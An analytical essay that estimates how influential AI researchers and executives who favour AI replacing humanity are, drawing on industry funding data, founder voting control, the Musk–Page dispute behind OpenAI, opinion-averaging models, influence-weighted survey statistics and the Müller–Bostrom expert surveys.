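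Training gives senior researchers years to influence junior ones, with varying results. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher in the 1980s, and they spent decades on the same unfashionable idea and shared a prize for it. They now disagree in public about whether AI is likely to wipe us out. Their case shows that people who work closely and very productively together can still disagree on such a question, though we can't tell from one pair how often students adopt their teachers' values.

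More of this hiring now happens in companies. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, two of whom worked in that research group. They argue that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. In North America, 21% of new PhDs in AI went to industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Companies also hired eight times as many AI professors away from US universities as they had in 2006.

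Researchers are also moving into AI from the rest of computer science. Lu and colleagues sorted researchers into AI, systems and theory, and found that 54% of nearly 919,000 moves between these areas ended in AI. That share is less striking given that there were only three areas, but AI gained more people than it lost in every year they studied. Those most likely to move were mid-career and fairly well established. They presumably already had settled opinions about humanity, and there is no sign that anyone's views on succession drew them to AI.

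### Money and computing power

Whoever pays for computers decides which large experiments happen. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson estimated that industry spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. Industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of university ones that year. Canada's national computing service for academics could meet only about 20% of the demand for the chips that AI research needs.

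Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Their share of papers at leading AI conferences, counting any paper with at least one company author, rose much less, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, but that universities remained the leading source of highly cited research. Academics can therefore still get their ideas noticed, but will probably need a company to try them at full scale.

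*Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that papers involving private companies get about twice as many citations as other papers, and that Google, OpenAI and Meta lead on the main measures. Companies also hire some of the best researchers and give them the biggest computers, so this doesn't show that a company's name alone doubles a paper's citations.

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research* describes how a small number of companies came to dominate a field that they used to share with universities. But a company can have great power over a field without any one person at the company having much. If 200 managers at Google each control a small part of its computing budget, Page's opinion may affect none of their decisions. They may all favour large language models simply because customers pay for them.

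### Voting control

At some companies, though, one or two people can overrule everybody else because their shares carry extra votes. If each of the founders' shares has ten votes and every other share has one, the founders can win any vote with a little over 9% of all shares.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has shares with ten votes, one vote and no vote. For years, its annual proxy statements to shareholders have shown that Page and Brin together hold slightly more than half of all votes. Neither has a majority alone, so Page could not impose a policy on Google if Brin and the other shareholders all opposed him. Brin's view of AI replacing humanity therefore matters about as much as Page's, but nobody seems to have checked what it is.

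Meta has a similar arrangement with one founder. According to its filings, Zuckerberg has held about 60% of the votes while owning less than a fifth of the company, so he can choose the whole board by himself. If the head of a laboratory had this much control and held the replacement view, he could appoint executives who agreed with him and dismiss those who didn't, and no other shareholder could stop him.

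Anthropic, by contrast, announced a structure in 2023 under which a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, would gain the power to choose most of the directors. Amodei's influence therefore depends more on his job and reputation than on his votes. Companies often rewrite voting rights when they first sell shares to the public, so the prospectus for that sale is the first place to check his current position.

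Formal control also has limits. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, which it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A founder who held a majority of votes and announced that humans should make way for machines might face a similar revolt, and his votes would give him much less power if the people who know how to build the models left. This is one reason the opinions of ordinary staff matter even in a company that one person controls.

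The evidence of influence would be stronger if a controlling owner had used these powers to promote replacement, for example by moving money from products to a project meant to create humanity's successor. No public record seems to show Page doing this, though far more is known about his powers than about how he has used them. He stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in 2019.

### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

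A leading scientist's effect on a field is hard to measure because we can't see what the field would have looked like without them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) addresses this problem by studying what happened after eminent life scientists died while still active.

They began with 12,935 elite researchers in the United States, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or winning grants, at a median age of 61. The team then used software that groups articles by content to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these people had been working.

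To find a comparison for each of these, the team looked for papers from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, whose senior author was an eminent scientist of about the same age who was still alive. This gave 31,142 control subfields. Publication in the two groups followed similar trends before the deaths, so a difference that appeared afterwards was probably due to the loss of the scientist.

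After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the control subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, leaving total output roughly unchanged. The newcomers mostly came from outside the subfield, rather than being its next most prominent researchers. They worked on its central questions but brought in outside ideas and were less likely to build on its earlier work. Their papers were also unusually highly cited, and the number that reached the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%.

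Only three of the 452 stars had sat on a panel that awarded government grants in the five years before their deaths, and only three had been journal editors, so the stars probably hadn't been using such positions to keep rivals out. The researchers think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a star. This fits the finding that newcomers' papers increased by about 13% where the star had been especially highly cited, and by only about 4% elsewhere. Newcomers also seemed to hold back when the star's old collaborators sat on grant panels or wrote many editorials, although several of these comparisons were too imprecise to be conclusive.

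The study is good evidence that one person can change the direction of a small field without giving orders. The effect appears to be about nine extra papers from outsiders for every 100 they would otherwise have published in the subfield, and those outsiders published correspondingly less elsewhere.

The result may not carry over to AI. The median subfield had only 58 articles at the time of death, and a biologist could enter one with a modest laboratory. Azoulay and colleagues warn that where research needs expensive equipment, insiders are more likely to take over, because they control access to it. They found effects of similar size in subfields that relied heavily on clinical trials, which are also costly, but those subfields made up only 10% of the sample and the estimates were imprecise. They also leave open whether the findings apply to company research, where markets influence what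 people work on.

A company also loses less when its head dies than a university laboratory does. If the head of an AI company died, its data centres would keep running and the board would appoint a successor. A controlling founder's shares would go to his heirs. Finally, the study measured what people published, and a biologist who stayed out of a subfield because of its star may have disagreed with him. Even a large effect of this kind in AI would therefore not show how many researchers share a leader's view of humanity.

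### A model of opinion averaging

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how people's beliefs change. Each person starts with an opinion, expressed as a number. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including their own, and the weights never change.

Imagine a laboratory leader with two colleagues. He gives his own opinion a weight of 0.8 and each of theirs 0.1. Each colleague gives 0.5 to his opinion and 0.5 to their own, and ignores the other colleague. Suppose his opinion starts at 100, meaning that AI should certainly replace humanity, and both of theirs start at 0.

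| Round | Leader | Each colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 50 |
| 2 | 74 | 65 |
| 3 | 72.2 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Eventually | 71.4 | 71.4 |

They end up agreeing on 71.4, which is 5/7 of the way to his original position. To see where the fraction comes from, call the weight of his opening opinion in the final consensus *w*. The colleagues' opening opinions share the other 1 − *w*. A person's final weight is the sum of what each member of the group gives them, multiplied by that member's own final weight. For the leader this means

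*w* = 0.8*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*)

so 0.7*w* = 0.5 and *w* = 5/7. Each colleague gets 1/7.

The leader is one of three people in the group, but he contributes over 70% of its final opinion, partly because his colleagues respect him and partly because he is stubborn. If he weighted all three opinions equally, his contribution would fall to 3/7 (about 43%), even if his colleagues respected him just as much. In a field of 1,000 people, a leader who still gave his own opinion a weight of 0.8, and got a weight of only 0.01 from each of the others, would contribute nearly 5% of the consensus, about 48 times his share of the field's members.

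Real fields don't converge like this. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award have listened to each other for decades and still disagree about the dangers of AI. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey split roughly three ways over how fast AI should advance, even after years of hearing from the same famous people.

One reason is that some people never change their views. Suppose Sutton stays at 100 and Bengio at 0 whatever anyone tells them. A researcher who gives each of them a weight of 0.25 and herself a weight of 0.5 will settle at 50. Her friend, who gives Sutton 0.4, Bengio 0.1 and herself 0.5, will settle at 80, and the four will never agree.

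People also change whom they listen to, whereas in the model, weights stay fixed. Someone who hears a colleague say that human extinction would be fine may stop trusting him on the subject, which lowers his weight. New students arrive every year with their own opinions, and events such as the release of ChatGPT can change everyone's views at once. It also isn't obvious that people average values at all. If I think a bridge will hold ten tonnes and an engineer tells me six, I should probably lower my estimate, but I have no reason to care any less about my children's survival because she tells me it doesn't matter.

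Lu and colleagues found a kind of convergence in computer science. The Gini coefficient for the keywords in papers rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, which means researchers were concentrating on fewer ideas. But they were converging on a technology that worked, and researchers can switch to Transformers in a month without changing their views on what the future should contain.

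DeGroot's weights can't be negative, so his model also leaves out people who hear a view and move away from it. Page's view may have had its greatest effect through people who reacted against it.

### The quarrel behind OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind, then the most ambitious AI laboratory, in January 2014. Musk already feared that AI might destroy humanity, and sometime in the next year or so he argued with Page about digital life replacing humans. In December 2015 Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that promised to benefit humanity as a whole. Ilya Sutskever left Google to become OpenAI's research director.

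Musk testified that Page, who controlled the leading AI company, did not care whether humans survived, so somebody had to build a rival run by people who did. If his account is right, Page's opinion changed the field greatly without persuading anyone, because it led Musk to put tens of millions of dollars into a competitor.

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023. So three of the five laboratories listed in the previous section trace back, directly or indirectly, to a project that Musk says he started because of Page. All three have said that they want AI to be good for people.

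Emails made public in the lawsuit complicate Musk's explanation. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a large research project whose results would belong to the world. Most reports place the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2015. His birthday is 28 June, so if they are right, Altman had proposed the project about a month earlier. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at a party in 2013, which would put it before Altman's proposal, as Musk's explanation requires. There may also have been more than one argument.

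In his email, Altman also gave a different motive, which was to have a rival to Google. Someone could want that without knowing anything about Page's philosophy, because one company controlling such a powerful technology is alarming whoever owns it. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman raised the same worry about OpenAI itself when they emailed Musk that the structure he wanted could give him sole control of an extremely powerful AI.

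Page's remark was therefore probably one cause among several. Musk already feared AI before the date most accounts give for their quarrel, and Altman had his own reasons. But Musk supplied much of the early money and helped persuade Sutskever to join, so anything that made him more determined could have mattered a lot. A 2015 message from Musk telling a donor or recruit about Page's opinion would support his account much better than testimony given 11 years later in a lawsuit about the company's purpose.

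The case also shows that opposing a view doesn't necessarily make the outcome it favours less likely. If Ball is right that competition pushes companies to hand decisions to machines, Musk may have brought AI rule closer by founding another competitor, although he meant to protect people. Anyone measuring Page's influence would have to decide whether to count effects that he didn't intend and that his opponents caused.

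### Whether Sutton's values spread with his methods

Companies now use reinforcement learning, which Sutton helped to develop, in training most leading AI systems. Their use of the method does not show that his outlook has spread through the field.

But the same argument works for Sutton's opponents. Nearly all of these systems are also neural networks, which the field owes largely to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. If using a method meant adopting its inventor's values, everyone who trains a neural network with reinforcement learning would both accept AI replacing humanity, as Sutton does, and be horrified by it, as Bengio is. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude, and says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Biologists likewise use Ronald Fisher's statistical methods every day, but very few share his enthusiasm for eugenics.

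A more careful version of the claim relies on Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which many AI researchers have read. The essay argues that general methods that use increasing amounts of computing power have repeatedly beaten systems into which researchers built their own knowledge. A reader who takes this to heart might come to see human ideas as an obstacle to machines, and might then find it easier to see humans that way too. That shift is psychologically possible, but the essay doesn't imply it, because someone can believe that a chess program learns best without human advice and still want humans to exist.

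To test whether Sutton passes on his values in person, a research team could put the survey's acceptance and preference questions to 200 of his former students and co-authors, and to 200 people who use the same methods, have similar careers and have never worked with him. If 9% of the first group and 3% of the second held the replacement view, the gap would be 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.6, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Similar answers from the two groups would count against the idea, though a gap of a few points could easily go undetected.

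Even a clear gap would not show whether he had convinced these people or they had chosen to work with him because they already agreed. To find out, the team would have to survey new students before they joined his group and again a few years later, and do the same with applicants who went elsewhere. If both sets of students started at 3% agreement and only his rose to 9%, that would be good evidence of influence. But so few people join one professor's group each year that the study would take decades or have to cover many professors with known views.

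It is easier to test the effect of his talks and interviews, because they reach thousands of people who have never met him. The team could randomly assign 3,000 researchers to watch either his interview with Patel or one of his technical lectures, then ask both groups the same questions a week and six months later. At Soares's talk at Harvard, the audience's typical estimate of the risk from AI rose within an hour, but there was no comparison group and nobody has reported whether the change lasted. Opinions about whether humanity should continue may also be much harder to change than probability estimates.

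## Comparing the share of people with the share of influence

If a research team asked everyone in a field about replacement and chose a way to score each person's influence, it could calculate the share of people who hold the view and the share of influence those people have.

Let *x* be 1 for a person who holds the view and 0 for anyone else, let *w* be the person's influence score, and let *n* be the number of people. With Σ meaning "add up over everyone", the headcount share is

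P = Σx ÷ n

and the influence-weighted share is

P_w = Σwx ÷ Σw

Suppose a team has four people, one with an influence score of 7 and three with scores of 1. If only one of them holds the view, the headcount share is 25%, but the weighted share is 70% if that person has the score of 7 and 10% if they have a score of 1.

### When the two shares differ

Dividing the top and bottom of the second fraction by n shows that P_w is the average of wx divided by the average of w. The covariance of w and x, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is the average of wx minus the product of the two separate averages, and the average of x is just P. So

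P_w − P = [mean(wx) − mean(w) × P] ÷ mean(w) = Cov(w, x) ÷ mean(w)

In the team of four, when the most influential person is the believer, the covariance is 1.125 and the average influence is 2.5. Dividing the covariance by the average influence gives 0.45, the gap of 45 points.

If the covariance is zero, the two shares are equal, no matter how unequally influence is distributed. Ten people could control an entire field, and the shares would still be equal if those ten held the view at the same rate as everyone else.

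People who study social networks use the same formula. In *Generalized friendship paradox in networks with tunable degree-attribute correlation* (2014), a person's weight is their number of contacts, so P_w is the share of believers among everyone's contacts, counting each person once for every contact they have. If believers have more contacts than average, the view will look more common than it is. *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (2015) examines how far this can distort people's impressions. Lanier and Teslo could therefore have described the people they knew accurately and still have overestimated how common a view was in the field. If believers have fewer contacts than average, the error goes the other way.

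### An example with 10,000 researchers

In a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers, 100 leaders have half of all the influence. Ten per cent of the leaders and 2% of the rest hold the replacement view.

| | Leaders | Everyone else | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Influence score of each person | 99 | 1 | |
| Total influence | 9,900 | 9,900 | 19,800 |
| People who hold the view | 10 | 198 | 208 |
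| Influence of those people | 990 | 198 | 1,188 |

Believers make up 208 of the 10,000 people, or 2.1%, but hold 1,188 of the 19,800 units of influence, or 6%. Leaders are 5% of the believers and have 83% of the believers' influence.

The correlation between influence in this field and favouring AI over humanity is about 0.06, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Influence is so unequal that even this correlation, which most survey teams would dismiss as too small, makes the share of influence held by people with this view nearly three times their share of the field.

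If one more leader came to hold the view, the weighted share would rise by half a percentage point, to 6.5%. Ninety-nine other researchers would have to adopt the view to have the same effect. Misclassifying one leader would also shift the weighted share by half a point, so a false positive that would barely change a headcount can noticeably distort the weighted share.

An ordinary random survey also measures the weighted share poorly. A sample of 1,500 people from this field would include about 15 leaders, whose answers would determine half of the weighted share. The margin of error would be under one point for the headcount share and roughly ten times as large for the weighted share. The team should sample the leaders separately, preferably all 100.

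### What 30 leaders can show

Leaders are busy, so a survey team may reach only a few of them. Suppose the team surveys 30 leaders chosen at random from a large group, and none holds the view. If the true share among leaders is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, nearly a tenth of the leaders could still hold the view.

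A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. If there are no cases among n people, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ n, which is 10% for 30 leaders. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends it for drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, since the drug may still cause it. The 95% standard is only a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* favours a formula that lets researchers choose a stricter one. At 99%, the limit rises to about 14%.

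The example has only 100 leaders, so 30 of them are a sizeable part of the group and the limit falls to 8%. The share among leaders, who hold half the influence, is then between 0% and 8%. The share for the other half is 2%, so the weighted share could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, which is from half the headcount share to more than double it.

Reaching nearly everyone helps much more, as *Missing data as data* points out with an example about burglaries. If 90 of the 100 leaders answered and none held the view, probably no more than one of the remaining ten would hold it, assuming those ten were simply too busy to answer. If they kept quiet because of their opinions, all ten could hold it.

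### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom made an early attempt to compare eminent researchers with others. They sent one short questionnaire to four groups: the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, members of a Greek association that admits only published AI researchers, people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence. Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted each of the three conferences.

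Respondents to the questionnaire had to assume that machines could one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The table gives the average probabilities, with the two good outcomes added together.

| Group | Replies | Good or extremely good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
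| Greek association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 61% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 41% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| General intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 53% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 52% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The Greek association comes closest to a group of ordinary researchers, and its members' answers barely differed from those of the most-cited authors. Both groups' median date for a 50% chance of such machines was 2050. The conference audiences stood out, but people who attend a conference in Oxford on general intelligence have presumably thought more than most about how it could go wrong. On this evidence, researchers' interests predicted their forecasts better than their prominence did.

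But 29 and 26 people are too few to rule out a difference of several points, and Greek researchers may not be typical of the rest of the field. The answers are also forecasts, and supporters of replacement could not identify themselves in response to this question or to AI Impacts' later one about outcomes.

Seventy-one of the 100 eminent authors didn't reply. Müller and Bostrom picked 17 of them at random, pressed them by personal email, and got two more answers. Both expected human-level machines sooner than the group's average, which is slight evidence against the suspicion that only enthusiasts had answered, but two people are too few to represent all 71. Some well-known people refuse on principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a speaker at Müller's conference, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time", and Dietterich similarly declined to answer AI Impacts later. Each refusal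 leaves the views of 1% of a group of 100 unknown, whereas a few refusals would barely affect a survey of thousands.

The bottom row of the table also weights each group by the number of replies it happened to send. People from the general intelligence conferences sent 42% of the replies, so the overall 18% for an extremely bad outcome mostly reflects them and the philosophers. If each group counted equally, the figure would be 14%, and if only the first two groups counted, it would be about 7%.

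Journalists then misreported both who had answered and what they were asked. Slashdot's *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI* (2015) quotes an article saying that 18% of "170 of the leading experts" believed superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe. Only 29 replies came from the most-cited list, and 18% was the average probability that people gave. The average would be the same if all 170 had put the chance at 18% and none expected it to happen.

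The survey also started a dispute over which experts to ask. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published his own survey and claimed in its subtitle that few of "the people who should really know" saw AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom had asked those people, because he surveyed the 100 most-cited researchers. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad result, whereas Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's question didn't measure concern about the threat, but only 29 of the 100 researchers answered Bostrom's survey, so "more than half" may mean only 15 people.

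### The 17 powerful people again

Answers are missing for most of the 17 people chosen earlier for their positions, so the share of them who hold the replacement view could be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Kestin and Soares, who used the same sentence in their Harvard questionnaire, the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If Hinton's appeal to Congress counts as opposition to replacement, these signatures should too. Counting them adds Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis to the opponents and lowers the highest possible share to 71%. As with Hinton, though, they might still accept a peaceful successor one day.

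Altman is the hardest of the three to code. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* reports that in 2017 he described two possible futures. In one, humanity is a bootloader for digital intelligence and then fades away; in the other, people merge with the machines. He had earlier said he would love to have his brain uploaded. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". All of this fits someone who wants people to be transformed but not replaced, and the coding table treats transformation and replacement separately.

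Critics who count belief in uploaded people together with belief in AI successors get a much higher figure. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* uses the name "The Mindset" for belief in a digital future that includes both, and lists Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg among the believers. Adding them to Sutton and Page would make five of the 17, or 29%, with the other 12 still unchecked.

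Keeping to replacement and counting the signatures, the range depends on whose influence matters:

| Who counts, each equally | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 people | 12% | 71% |
| The five Turing Award winners | 20% | 60% |
| The 12 people with company positions | 8% | 75% |
| The four controlling owners | 25% | 100% |

The 25% in the last row is Page alone, and depends on Musk's memory of an old argument.

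Between 0% and 88% of the 17 could hold the handover view, because none is known to prefer AI rule to human self-government and only Altman and Amodei have clearly rejected it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports Amodei's denial alongside two of his earlier remarks. He said in February 2026 that people would want to turn some "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders" and give people orders. The first remark is about delegation and the second is a forecast, so he still counts as rejecting the view.

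Even if a full search found that Sutton and Page were the only two believers among the 17, it would not establish that powerful people are more likely to hold the view. If 3% of the field held it, and people got these positions regardless of their opinions, two or more of the 17 would be believers about 9% of the time. Sutton and Page would still have whatever influence they have, but two cases are too few to safely predict that the next group of leaders would include a larger share of believers than the field does.

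It is also not yet possible to calculate a share weighted by influence for the whole field, because nobody has surveyed the researchers outside the 17. If the 17 had a fifth of all influence, divided equally among them, Sutton and Page would contribute 2.4 percentage points, and the researchers outside the group could add anything from 0 to 80.

### Objections to weighting by influence

A weighted share measures only the kind of influence that the scores count. Citations mostly reflect influence over algorithms, but the dispute about replacement concerns goals. Someone who invents a faster way to train a network may have no say in what a company trains it to do, while a colleague with no technical papers may have a great deal. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Google DeepMind has hired two philosophy professors, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin, and that OpenAI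 has made Ball its head of strategic futures. Scores based on machine-learning citations would give all three hardly any weight, though their jobs probably involve questions about goals more than most engineers' jobs do. A team could instead give points to people who write a model's rules of behaviour or approve its release, but companies seldom publish who they are.

People with little standing can also become influential suddenly. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* notes that the political panic about AI in autumn 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons. The day before, any score based on rank, budget or citations would have put him near the bottom. The team could raise his score afterwards, but it would then be choosing weights after learning people's opinions, and could produce almost any answer it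 liked.

Even weights chosen in good faith can reverse a result. *Misrepresenting Scientific Consensus on COVID-19* (2021) compares Twitter posts that supported the scientific consensus with posts that opposed it. The supporting posts got more likes and retweets and came from accounts with more followers, but the opposing posts did better relative to the number of followers. Either measure is a defensible way to judge which side had more influence.

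Claims about AI researchers often rely on a cruder weight, the fame of the employer. In *the people who want ai to replace humanity*, Samuel supported her statement that the view is "becoming highly influential" partly by naming the laboratories whose staff came to the symposium. But employees of the same laboratory can differ greatly in influence, and a guest from Google DeepMind might run a division or have joined last month. "Becoming" also implies a change, so testing the claim would require weighted shares from two years, calculated with the same weights. The fairest approach is to publish several sets of weights before collecting opinions, then report the result for each set.

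Whatever weights are used, a weighted share doesn't show whether one company could act alone or the others could veto it. Imagine 20 companies, each able to build an AI that would replace humanity, and each with a 3% chance of having a leader who would do it. If the leaders are equally influential, the expected weighted share is 3%. If a single company is enough, the chance that at least one has such a leader is about 46%. If all 20 have to agree, the chance that they would is practically zero. Whether one company can act alone therefore matters far more than whether the share is 3% or 6%.

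Some people outside the field also hold vetoes. In June 2026, according to Hashim, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and Altman told his staff that the government would approve customers one at a time. The officials who made that decision aren't AI researchers, so no survey of the field would count their views.
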